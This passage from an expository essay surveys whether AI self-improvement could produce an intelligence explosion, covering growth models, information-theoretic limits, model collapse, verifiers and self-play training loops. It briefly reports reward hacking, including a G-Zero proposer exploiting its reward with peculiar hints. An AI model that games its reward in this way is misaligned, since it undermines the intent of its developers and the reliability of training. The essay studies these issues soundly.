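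They then divide self-improvement into three mechanisms, by analogy with human evolution. "Genetic" improvement changes the code and design of AI systems. "Memetic" improvement works through outputs such as proofs, tools and papers, which later systems learn from or use. "Cooperative" improvement comes from specialisation, which frees resources that a group of agents can reinvest. They class AlphaZero as memetic because its design stayed the same while each version learned from the games of earlier ones. So even if that kind of loop stalls in language models, the other two mechanisms and the other three pathways remain.

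But they don't treat self-improvement as the likely main source of progress. They call its role in the transition "unclear" and say that it might fizzle out fairly quickly, especially if feedback and evaluation can't keep up, or that the resources it needs might grow too fast. Scaling is the only pathway with a historical record to fit a forecast to.

### Adding up the gains

Suppose the first round of automated research adds 10 points on a single scale of AI capability. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and their total approaches 20 but never passes it. In general, if each gain is q times the previous one and q is below 1, the total approaches the first gain divided by 1 − q, so the limit is 100 when q is 0.9. If every round adds 10, the total has no limit, and if each round adds more than the last, progress accelerates.

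Shrinking gains don't always imply a limit. If the nth round adds 10/n, the gains are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on, and their total eventually exceeds any number, but very slowly. After 1,000 rounds, it is only about 75. From the first few rounds, it would be hard to tell this series from one whose total never passes 20.

The same progress can also look linear or exponential depending on the scale used to measure it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, Ord (2026) points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in rating points but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

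Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still speed up AI progress when people are also making advances. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease, to describe whether improvements amplify themselves. In one scenario the number stays below 1 throughout, so there is no explosion, but feedback still brings AGI forward by about 2.7 years and superintelligence by about 22. These figures depend on illustrative settings and aren't forecasts, but they show how a modest effect can compound over a long period.

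### Returns to research effort

Economists usually model this feedback with an equation for the growth of technology. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = E^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when research labour grows. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

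Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and whether it rises or falls depends on the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each improvement adds enough research labour to more than make up for the next one being harder, and the growth rate rises. If r is exactly 1, the rate stays constant. If r is below 1, it falls.

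Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Averaging the exponents gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months.

This depends heavily on the estimates, and two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. The average λ is also odd, because it is above 1, which means adding researchers makes each of them more productive, when duplicated work should make each less productive. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months instead of 17. The calculation also assumes full automation and no other bottlenecks.

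Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two of the paper's nine coauthors say the most uncertain link is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models improve. They list many ways an acceleration could fade, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

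The simple model also treats better researchers and more researchers as interchangeable, which is another weakness that bears on the ceiling. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that if this were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the research output per unit of computing on tasks AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

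If AI can do a share α of the tasks and L is the number of human researchers, total research output can never exceed

L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily more work on some tasks can make up for less work on others. Suppose AI could do 90% of research tasks but never more. If σ is zero, so that nothing can make up for a missing task, unlimited computing would raise research output at most tenfold over humans alone. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold. Either would be a huge but one-time increase. Ideas would keep getting harder to find while research output stayed below a fixed maximum, so growth would eventually slow.

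An explosion in this model requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, each with a return above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs across the published evidence, though Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

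The capability estimate assumes that recent trends continue, so it doesn't show that a ceiling on ability is the lesser worry. It relies on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. If models hit a ceiling on the remaining tasks, the time horizon would stop growing or stop tracking research ability, and the estimate of 3.45 would no longer apply.

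### How long each round takes

In the continuous equation, if r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord calls this singular growth. Researchers who use such models don't generally expect A to become infinite, but they think the equation could describe a long stretch of A's growth. Ord argues that singular growth is harder to get than the equation suggests, because real improvements come in rounds. Someone has to design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time.

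Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds. Ord proves that growth in such a process is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The total time T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … stays finite, however many rounds there are.
- The total gain grows without limit.

If the rounds last 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, so a constant gain of 10 points per round would be enough for singular growth. But if every round takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so growth can't be singular no matter how fast the gains increase. Rounds of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth lasting 12/n months, don't shrink fast enough either, because their total length has no limit. And if the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 points and so on, shorter rounds only bring the total close to 20 sooner.

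Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round of improvement takes can get arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making process might take decades, and better pretraining takes months. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds, but those gains would probably run out quickly unless the model also changed. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while AI shortened the rounds, then continue at a fast but constant percentage rate, and then level off.

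Ord's theorem rules out a singularity, but an explosion could still be fast and might be dangerous without one. If every round took a month and doubled A, A would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord also notes that running the human-only trajectory ten times faster would bring a decade of progress every year.

### Where a ceiling would enter

If the ceiling applies only to a single run of reinforcement learning, progress starts more slowly because each run adds less. It then takes more rounds, or more new base models, before AI systems are good enough to do most of the research. After that, the growth equations are unchanged. The delay could still be long. Changing a scaffold or running more reinforcement learning can be quick, but the ceiling limits both. Replacing the base model avoids the ceiling, but Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can take three months or more.

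If self-training has a ceiling no matter how many rounds are run, each base model eventually reaches a plateau. Suppose successive rounds add 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, for a total of 20 points. A new base model that starts 15 points above the old one could then reach 35 points above the old one's starting point. Progress would continue in steps, at a pace that depends on how often somebody builds a better base model. The plateau is temporary if AI systems can build better base models themselves. Otherwise it lasts until people build one, and Tadepalli's limit on research output applies in the meantime.

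Only a ceiling on AI research itself would force a hard stop, because the gains from every route together would then add up to a finite total. Some such limit must exist, since computing and physics have limits, but it is unclear whether it is close to what AI can do now. Ord lists several possible stopping points far below perfect intelligence, including the limits of neural networks, of the available training data and of the AI that starts the process. *Recursive Criticality* also assumes a finite frontier, but treats it as a limit on one research paradigm, not on AI in general. We can learn almost nothing about where these limits are from pass@k experiments on small models.

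### If the researchers share the ceiling

The obvious objection is that the AI system designing the next base model is itself built on a base model. If reinforcement learning has made the system reliable only at kinds of research that its base model could already do, it may be excellent at tuning known methods but never produce a replacement for them. Automated research can go around the ceiling only if the system's base model could already produce the ideas that this requires.

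Genewein and colleagues attribute past gains in efficiency largely to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. A good idea also has to be found only once. Even a model that proposes a valuable change only once in 10,000 attempts could be useful if a laboratory could test every proposal, because every later model could benefit from that change.

Testing is the hard part, because trying out a new training method costs far more than checking a proof. At $1,000 per experiment, testing 10,000 proposals would cost $10 million, which a large company could afford. But if the proposals could be judged only in full-sized training runs, testing all 10,000 would be impossible. The AI would then need good judgement about which ideas to try, and a ceiling might limit that judgement.

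Genewein and colleagues discuss a stronger version of the objection, which they call the abstraction barrier. The hypothesis, from their coauthor Alexander Lerchner, is that AI trained on human concepts can recombine them but can't form new ones from raw observations. They illustrate it with a thought experiment much like Silver and Sutton's about Newtonian physics. Recent AI proofs of open problems don't settle whether the hypothesis is true, because a proof can be new without containing a new concept. If the barrier is real, discovery might proceed only as fast as experiments on the physical world allow. But Genewein and colleagues think that large groups of AI systems could still greatly exceed what people can do, even if no single system did.

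### Experiments and computing power

A shortage of research labour seems unlikely once AI can do the work. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, so OpenAI's daily capacity would be enough for about 20 million AI researchers. This estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an expert AI researcher would cost no more to run than today's models do.

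But 20 million researchers would have to share one company's chips for their experiments. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms alone wouldn't remove this bottleneck, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for large training runs by the same factor. The bottleneck may be much weaker if researchers can learn enough by extrapolating from small experiments. Nobody knows whether they can, and for the near future the shortage of compute for experiments seems a more serious obstacle than the elicitation ceiling.

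The estimates of r are also less reliable if computing is scarce, because they come from years when computing and software improved together. Some of the progress credited to research may have depended on larger machines, which Chan and colleagues say would bias the estimates upwards. But most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and scaffolds, which could bias them downwards.

Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic about the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They estimate that effective computing, which combines the amount of hardware with algorithmic efficiency, grows about tenfold a year, so a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year. Part of this growth comes from heavy spending on new chips, as they acknowledge.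 With a fixed stock of chips and algorithms that become three times as efficient each year, reaching 18 times as many researchers would take about 2.6 years, and each researcher would have no more chips for experiments than before.

### Problems that only the world can supply

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even if none of these obstacles stops automated AI research, it wouldn't quickly produce a system that is superhuman at most things. Getting good at a task takes practice on problems, and for most tasks those problems come only from slow and expensive contact with the world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An AI improving itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at its tests, but much of that improvement wouldn't carry over to real work.

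Reed compares training language models on most jobs to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. The internet has plenty of advice about negotiating or running a company, but few records of the steps people took and the results. Even a more efficient learner needs some data, and Reed thinks that for many tasks the relevant data doesn't exist.

He thinks simulation doesn't solve the problem, because the AI couldn't check that the simulation was right. As an example, he notes that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on a popular programming benchmark. He also makes a more speculative argument, based on the economist Friedrich Hayek's work. Whether a product is good depends on the preferences of millions of people, who reveal them only when they choose whether to buy it. No simulator, however intelligent, could supply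 information that nobody had generated yet.

Reed accepts that programming is an exception, because the internet contains programmers' actual work and AI companies can test coding models on their own problems. Much of AI research is programming, so his argument allows for an explosion in the ability to do AI research, but it doesn't justify assuming that expertise in medicine, war or business would follow within months.

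The best reply is that AI researchers might discover a much better way of learning, so that a system could be deployed knowing little about a job and learn it quickly. Reed doubts that anyone could develop such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This doubt is probably the weakest step in his argument, because a laboratory could compare learning methods on thousands of unfamiliar games, programs and scientific datasets. A method that learned all of them quickly might well do the same with jobs outside the laboratory, though only a trial there would confirm it.

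AI companies can also train models on feedback from the outside world without always waiting long for it. Genewein and colleagues expect that interactions with millions or billions of users could supply a great deal of training data just beyond what current models can do. Feedback on a piece of writing or a program can arrive within minutes, so models could improve at such tasks almost as fast as the research allowed. But results for a new drug or a company's strategy may take years, and faster AI research would do little to shorten the wait.

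## Whether a closed loop can produce knowledge it did not start with

Feedback from the outside world is often slow, so it matters how far a model could get without any. An argument from information theory gives a bleak answer:

1. A loop with no outside input can only transform what it already has. The model writes its own training data, and the next version learns from that data.
2. Processing cannot add information.
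3. So no version can know more than the one before it, however many rounds the loop runs.

If this is right, self-training fails for a reason that better exploration or a better curriculum couldn't fix.

### What the inequality rules out

The claim that processing cannot add information comes from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem about mutual information. The mutual information of X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in any of eight cities. Naming the city takes 3 bits, and a message that narrows the choice to four cities provides 1 bit. The theorem covers any case in which Z depends on X only through Y:

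I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Someone who has only the message can't extract more than 1 bit of information about the parcel's location, whatever calculations they do. Random numbers don't help either, because they are unrelated to its location.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to self-training. Let X be whatever determines which answers are right, and Z₁, Z₂, Z₃ and so on the successive versions of the model. If each version learns only from the previous version's outputs, then I(X; Zₜ₊₁) can't exceed I(X; Zₜ). An outside signal S, such as a verifier, changes the bound to

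I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

The extra term is the information about the task that the signal adds to what the model already contains. Li and colleagues also describe a loop without such a signal, in which a judge model worked out its own criteria for good answers and trained repeatedly on its own judgments. It accepted fewer answers each round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers stayed the same.

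Pure imitation does not tend to improve a model. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, point out that when a new model is trained to reproduce an old one's outputs, an exact copy achieves the lowest possible loss. Any pressure to improve has to come from something else, such as a reward or a filter.

The inequality sets an upper limit but doesn't predict that a model will get worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use it in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* to help explain a 15-round run in which a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and then fell to 28.9%. But their implementation notes show that this run graded answers against the correct ones, so outside information was available in every round. The inequality would have allowed the model to keep improving, so the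 decline must have had another cause.

### Short rules with long consequences

AlphaZero became superhuman at chess with no input beyond the rules, so it looks like a counterexample. Li and colleagues would reply that the rules are an outside signal, because they determine who wins. Zenil and colleagues likewise don't count self-play or proof checking as closed loops.

That reply leaves the puzzle unsolved. AlphaZero had the rules of chess from the start, and they fit on a few pages. If we count them as part of the loop, every game result can be calculated from what the loop began with. The inequality then rules out any gain in information, yet the program got enormously better. Mathematics raises the same problem, because a few axioms and a fixed proof checker already determine which proofs are valid.

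Shannon's theory counts only uncertainty that no amount of computation could remove. The rules of chess settle which move is best in any position, so an observer with unlimited computing has no uncertainty about it, and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. That is true but has no bearing on whether a program with limited computing will get better at chess. The argument fails because its premise, that processing can't add information, uses the word in Shannon's sense, while its conclusion is about knowledge in the ordinary sense, which includes being able to find the best move.

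Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, has the same limitation. AlphaZero's trained network takes up megabytes, but a short program containing the rules, the training algorithm and the random seed would eventually reproduce it, so by this measure training added almost nothing.

Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference between having information and having access to it with a list of 1,024 entries, one of which is a 1 and the rest 0s. The list contains all 10 bits needed to locate the 1. A learner gains an average of 5.5 of those bits by reading half the entries and the other 4.5 by reading the rest, even though the list never changes.

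### Information for an observer with limited computing

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build the observer's limits into the definition of information. Let X be some data and T a limit on computing time. Consider every program P that can, within that limit, both generate data and calculate the probability P(X) of any particular data. Among these, P* is the program that minimises

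|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits. The second term is the average number of further bits needed to specify the actual data, given the program's probabilities. For the best program P*, the two parts get names of their own:

- **Epiplexity** is the length of P*. It measures the structure that an observer with this much computing can learn from the data.
- **Time-bounded entropy** is the second term for P*. It measures what still looks random to that observer.

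A repeating pattern has little entropy and little epiplexity. A photograph with its pixels shuffled has a lot of entropy but almost no epiplexity, since there is nothing to learn except that the pixels are unpredictable.

Under these definitions, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator can stretch a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited computing could try every seed, so for that observer the output contains at most 256 bits of information. Finzi and colleagues proved that for an observer restricted to efficient algorithms, the output of a secure generator has almost the maximum entropy for its length. But the output's epiplexity stays close to constant, so the new information is useless for learning.

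Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to see when computation creates something learnable. Each automaton is a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a rule. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps from random starting rows and trained transformers to predict the last row from the first.

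| Rule | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | learned almost at once | low | low |
| 30 | none | high | low |
| 54 | slow but continuing | medium | high |

The three rules are equally short and ran for the same number of steps, but only rule 54 produced much for a model to learn. Its rows contain patterns that move and collide, and a model that can't work through all 48 steps can still predict a good deal by learning how these patterns behave. In another experiment with rule 54, models that could write out the intermediate steps did better once they had enough compute, probably because they had learned the short rule itself. The measured epiplexity then dropped sharply. The amount of structure to learn therefore depends on the learner as well as the data.

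Chess and mathematics presumably resemble rule 54 more than rule 30, which would explain how AlphaZero could learn so much from so few rules. But epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is useful. In one test on chess records, Finzi and colleagues trained some models to predict the moves and then the final board, and others to predict the board first. The board-first order had higher epiplexity, and models trained on it were later better at judging which side was ahead but no better at chess puzzles. The estimates are also approximate, because they come from training particular neural networks. Epiplexity shows that a closed loop can generate new things to learn, but not whether a language model training on its own problems will generate enough of them.

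### Conditions for a closed system to keep improving

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks what such a system would need. In Schaul's definition, a closed system takes in nothing from outside while it runs. An observer judges the system's performance but can't pass the verdict back, so the system has to learn from feedback that it generates internally. Schaul argues that it can master any capability the observer cares about if it meets three conditions:

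- **Feedback:** the internal feedback must be informative and stay aligned with the observer's goal.
- **Coverage:** the system must keep generating sufficiently broad data, including in every area the observer cares about.
- **Scale:** it must have enough computing power and memory.

Schaul illustrates this with a system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2024. The system starts with a proof checker and a collection of theorems and conjectures. It earns a reward for each new proof and can state lemmas to reuse in later ones. In the example, it eventually proves the hypothesis. Li and colleagues would call this loop open because it has a verifier, while Schaul calls it closed because it receives no outside input after the start. Their disagreement is limited to where the loop's boundary lies.

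The coverage condition is closely related to the dispute over the elicitation ceiling, because even perfect feedback can't reward an answer that the system never finds. The feedback condition is a separate difficulty, because reinforcement learning corrects behaviour that earns a low reward but can't correct the reward itself. A system that trains long enough on a flawed reward will probably learn to exploit the flaw.

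Schaul thought that no training method for language models in 2024 gave good enough feedback. Predicting the next token ties a model to real text, but doing it well isn't the same as being useful, and it gives no guidance beyond the training data. Human preferences reflect what people want, but collecting them brings in feedback from outside the loop. A reward model trained on those preferences keeps the loop closed but can be exploited. RLVR has since supplied better feedback in mathematics and programming, which Schaul already regarded as the easier case. For language in general, Schaul proposed many narrow games, each with its own scoring rule, and a critic that only has to judge which games are worth playing.

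The hardest part of the problem is meeting the feedback condition, which a closed system can do only if what it starts with already determines the right answer. Schaul imagines a circle of philosophers who debate undisturbed for thousands of years. They might develop a great deal of logic and mathematics. But if they argued about how many moons Jupiter has, no scoring rule they could invent would reliably favour the right number, because none of them has observed the moons.

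### What happens without selection

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested a loop with no feedback. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models were worse at predicting the real articles. These models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some text that it would practically never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, performance fell only slightly.

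This happens partly because rare expressions disappear. If an expression occurs once in 1,000 samples on average, a set of 1,000 samples will miss it about 37% of the time. A model that copies the frequencies in that set will never use the expression, and neither will models trained on its output. Variety can be measured as the chance that two random draws differ. Zenil and colleagues calculate that each round of sampling and copying removes an average of 1/N of the remaining variety, where N is the number of samples. With 1,000 samples per round, about 63% of the original variety is gone after 1,000 rounds.

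This result depends on discarding the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that models avoid collapse when synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it. The share of real data can even shrink towards zero. In a simple model by Zenil and colleagues that ignores sampling noise, real data making up 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of successive updates eventually removes all of the initial error. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error is never removed.

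Selecting which outputs to train on makes a much larger difference. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its single best guess was accurate to within 1% on 20.2% of problems. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate on 60.4% of problems, but the candidate it rated most likely was accurate on only 19.2%. The model often produced an accurate answer without ranking it first, so a verifier could select much better training data than the model could by itself.

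The verifier doesn't have to be perfect. Feng and colleagues proved this for a simplified problem in which a model learns to sort items into two classes from synthetic labels. Let φ be the chance that the verifier keeps a correct label and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. With unlimited data, the trained model becomes as accurate as possible if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

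1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The model learns the exact opposite of the truth once wrong labels outnumber correct ones among those kept. Without a filter, this happens when more than 50% of the labels are wrong. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones raises that threshold to 75%.

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which filtered synthetic data beat unfiltered data and sometimes a full human-written dataset.

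The verifier's errors matter more over many rounds. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear regression that repeated filtering and retraining eventually brings the model to the verifier's estimate. Early gains then level off, and they may reverse if that estimate is wrong. Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. With a verifier, its digits became about as clear as those from a generator trained on 60,000 real images, but they degraded badly without one. These results fit the inequality well, since the model gained only the information the verifier supplied.

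### What computing can replace

Zenil and colleagues distinguish two ways a system can keep learning. It can work out more of what follows from the information it has, or it can make new observations. Computation can replace data only in the first case. For example, a program given the rules of chess can generate as many games as its computing power allows, and one with a proof checker can find new theorems without human help.

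The data-processing inequality does apply in full to facts that can only be learned by observation. If everything in a model's training text leaves two drugs equally likely to be the safer one, the model's guess will be no better than a coin toss, however long it reasons. A clinical trial might answer the question.

Many questions are a mixture of the two. Pretraining text records a vast number of observations, and nobody has worked out everything that follows from them. A closed loop might connect results from two fields and arrive at a hypothesis that no person has considered. It could also estimate how likely the hypothesis is to be true, but if the existing evidence doesn't settle the question, someone still has to run the experiment.

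Even when an answer follows from known rules, it may be too hard to compute. An encrypted message and its original text may be enough to determine the key, but with a good cipher nobody has the computing power to find it. Rule 30 is a smaller example, since eight bits determine every row and the models still learned nothing.

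## Whether a model can keep setting itself useful problems

AlphaZero always had a well-matched opponent because it played itself, but a language model needs a steady supply of suitable problems. A proof checker or a Python interpreter can check the model's answers but can't supply those problems. In self-play for language models, a proposer writes the problems and a solver trains on them. If the problems don't stay hard enough as the solver gets better, it stops improving, even with a perfect verifier.

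### Problems that an interpreter can mark

The best-known system of this kind is *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025). One language model plays both roles, and every problem concerns a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest:

- In deduction, it sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output, and finds an input that produces it.
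- In induction, it sees examples of inputs and outputs, and writes the program.

For a deduction or abduction problem, the model first acts as proposer and writes a program and an input. The interpreter runs the program, rejects it if it crashes, and records the output, so no person has to supply the answer. The model then attempts the problem several times as solver, and the interpreter checks each attempt. Finally, reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

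This arrangement lets a model set problems that it can't solve. Suppose the proposer writes a program that multiplies two numbers and picks two large primes as the input. The interpreter computes the product instantly, but a solver that sees only the product has to factor it. The model's own skill therefore doesn't limit how hard its problems can be, though hard problems may not be worth solving.

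The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, except that the reward is zero if the solver always fails. With eight attempts, a problem that the solver gets right once earns 0.875, one that it gets right seven times earns 0.125, and one that it always gets right earns nothing. This pushes the proposer towards the hardest problems that can still provide a training signal.

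*R-Zero* (2025) trains two copies of a model in turn, one to propose ordinary mathematics questions and one to solve them, without an interpreter. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. The proposer gets the most reward when about half of the attempts match that answer, and loses reward for repeating its own wording. R-Zero can use any question with a short answer, but disagreement among the answers is ambiguous, because both hard questions and badly worded ones produce it.

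Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, compares the two methods on Qwen3-4B-Base. The scores are percentages of problems solved with one attempt:

| Test | Base model | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.6 | 89.3 | 92.1 |
| MATH500 | 68.2 | 76.2 | 79.6 |
| Minerva | 42.3 | 38.2 | 52.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 34.8 | 38.5 | 44.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
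| AIME 2025 | 10.3 | 13.3 | 9.6 |

Absolute Zero trained only on code problems, yet it improved on five of these six mathematics tests. Practice at following programs step by step apparently helps with mathematics too.

The size of the gains is much less certain. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested the same base model and got 87.0% on GSM8K and 75.6% on MATH500, well above the scores in the table. Their scores for R-Zero, 92.3% and 77.8%, were close to Mishra's. R-Zero's gain on MATH500 is therefore 11 points by Mishra's measurements and 2 by theirs. As in Karan and Du's comparison, some of the apparent gain probably comes from testing the base model under unfavourable conditions.

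### Two rounds or ten

The case for self-play depends on whether the model keeps improving, and in most published loops it stops improving early. In Chu and colleagues' comparison, R-Zero and G-Zero both peaked in the second round and then declined.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, wanted a loop for open-ended requests, such as writing an email, where a majority vote makes no sense. Their proposer writes a request together with a short hint. The solver answers once without the hint and once with it. The proposer's reward is the average, over the tokens of the unaided answer, of

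log P(token without the hint) − log P(token with the hint)

A high value means the hint makes the solver's unaided answer much less likely, which suggests the hint supplied something the solver was missing. The solver then trains to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint, so that it can write such answers unaided.

Two rounds of this brought small gains. The average score on seven measures of conversation, instruction-following and mathematics rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance could explain much of the difference.

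When Huang and colleagues tried a third round on the Llama model, training collapsed because the solver's answers had become so short that the quality filter rejected all 1,994 candidate pairs, leaving nothing to train on. They think the proposer had partly learned to exploit its reward by writing peculiar hints that shifted the solver's probabilities without offering useful guidance. The way they averaged over tokens also favoured short answers.

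J-Zero, from August 2026, got much further. It adds a judge, a separate model that scores answers, and trains it alongside the proposer and solver. The proposer trains to write tasks on which the solver scores badly, and the solver trains on those where its scores vary most. The judge trains on pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced. For some pairs, J-Zero assumes that the solver's answer is better than the proposer's, because only the solver practises answering. For others, it assumes that an answer produced by breaking the task into parts and combining the results is better than one produced in one go.

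The table gives Chu and colleagues' average scores. The checkable tests cover mathematics, general reasoning and instruction-following, and the open-ended ones cover conversation and creative writing.

| Method | 4B, checkable | 4B, open-ended | 8B, checkable | 8B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.9 | 9.6 | 50.7 | 13.2 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 | 53.1 | 15.3 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 | 55.0 | 15.5 |
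| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 | 58.6 | 23.4 |

When its judge was also trained, the 4-billion-parameter model improved in every round through the tenth, when the experiment ended. With a frozen judge, it kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off, finishing at 52.7 on the checkable tests and 16.4 on the open-ended ones. This suggests that a frozen judge can limit how far the model improves, and that training the judge can delay the plateau.

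Some of the judge's training data was poor at first. When Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers, it preferred the one assembled from parts only 21% of the time in the first round, but more than half the time from the fourth round on, and eventually 70 to 80% of the time. Agreement on the pairs that set the solver against the proposer fell from 88% to about 66%, so the judge always had at least one fairly reliable source of training data.

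Ten rounds is also a fairly short run. Each round updates the solver 15 times, for a total of 150 updates, compared with 450 in one of Yue and colleagues' runs. J-Zero also did not start entirely from scratch, because its judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference data curated by people and AI together. Some of the improvement may come from the solver learning to produce the kinds of answers that model already scored highly.

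The main results for G-Zero, J-Zero and Mishra's own system include no comparison with the base model at large k. Huang and colleagues drew 32 answers to each AIME problem but reported the average score rather than whether any answer was right. These experiments therefore can't show whether self-play took a model past its elicitation ceiling.

J-Zero's absolute scores give little reason to think a model can keep improving by setting itself problems. On AIME 2024, J-Zero raised the 4-billion-parameter model from 9.0% to 16.2%. Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model on competition problems with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its score on AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. The test conditions differed, but ten rounds of self-set problems seem to have improved the model about as much as one conventional run. That is useful if human-written problems are scarce.

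### Ways the proposer goes wrong

The problems a model sets itself often become too similar. Mishra grouped the roughly 12,500 human-written problems of the MATH dataset into 128 clusters by meaning, then checked which clusters each proposer's questions fell into. The untrained model's questions fell into 89 clusters, but after R-Zero training they fell into only 65, and one cluster held 951 questions, roughly two-fifths of the total. Almost all of these asked for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another, with small changes to the polynomials.

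R-Zero's penalty for repetition didn't prevent this because it compares the wording of questions within a single batch. A proposer can avoid the penalty by changing a few symbols, and it can return to the same topic in the next batch.

Mishra's system, Prism, remembers which clusters it has visited. A question earns a reward only if between 50% and 90% of the solver's answers agree, and the reward is larger for a rarely visited cluster:

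reward = difficulty score × (1 + 5e^(−n/m))

Here n is a running count of questions in that cluster and m is the average count over all clusters. An unvisited cluster multiplies the difficulty score by 6, an average one by about 2.8, and a very crowded one by just over 1. Because the two parts are multiplied, an unusual question that is far too hard still scores zero.

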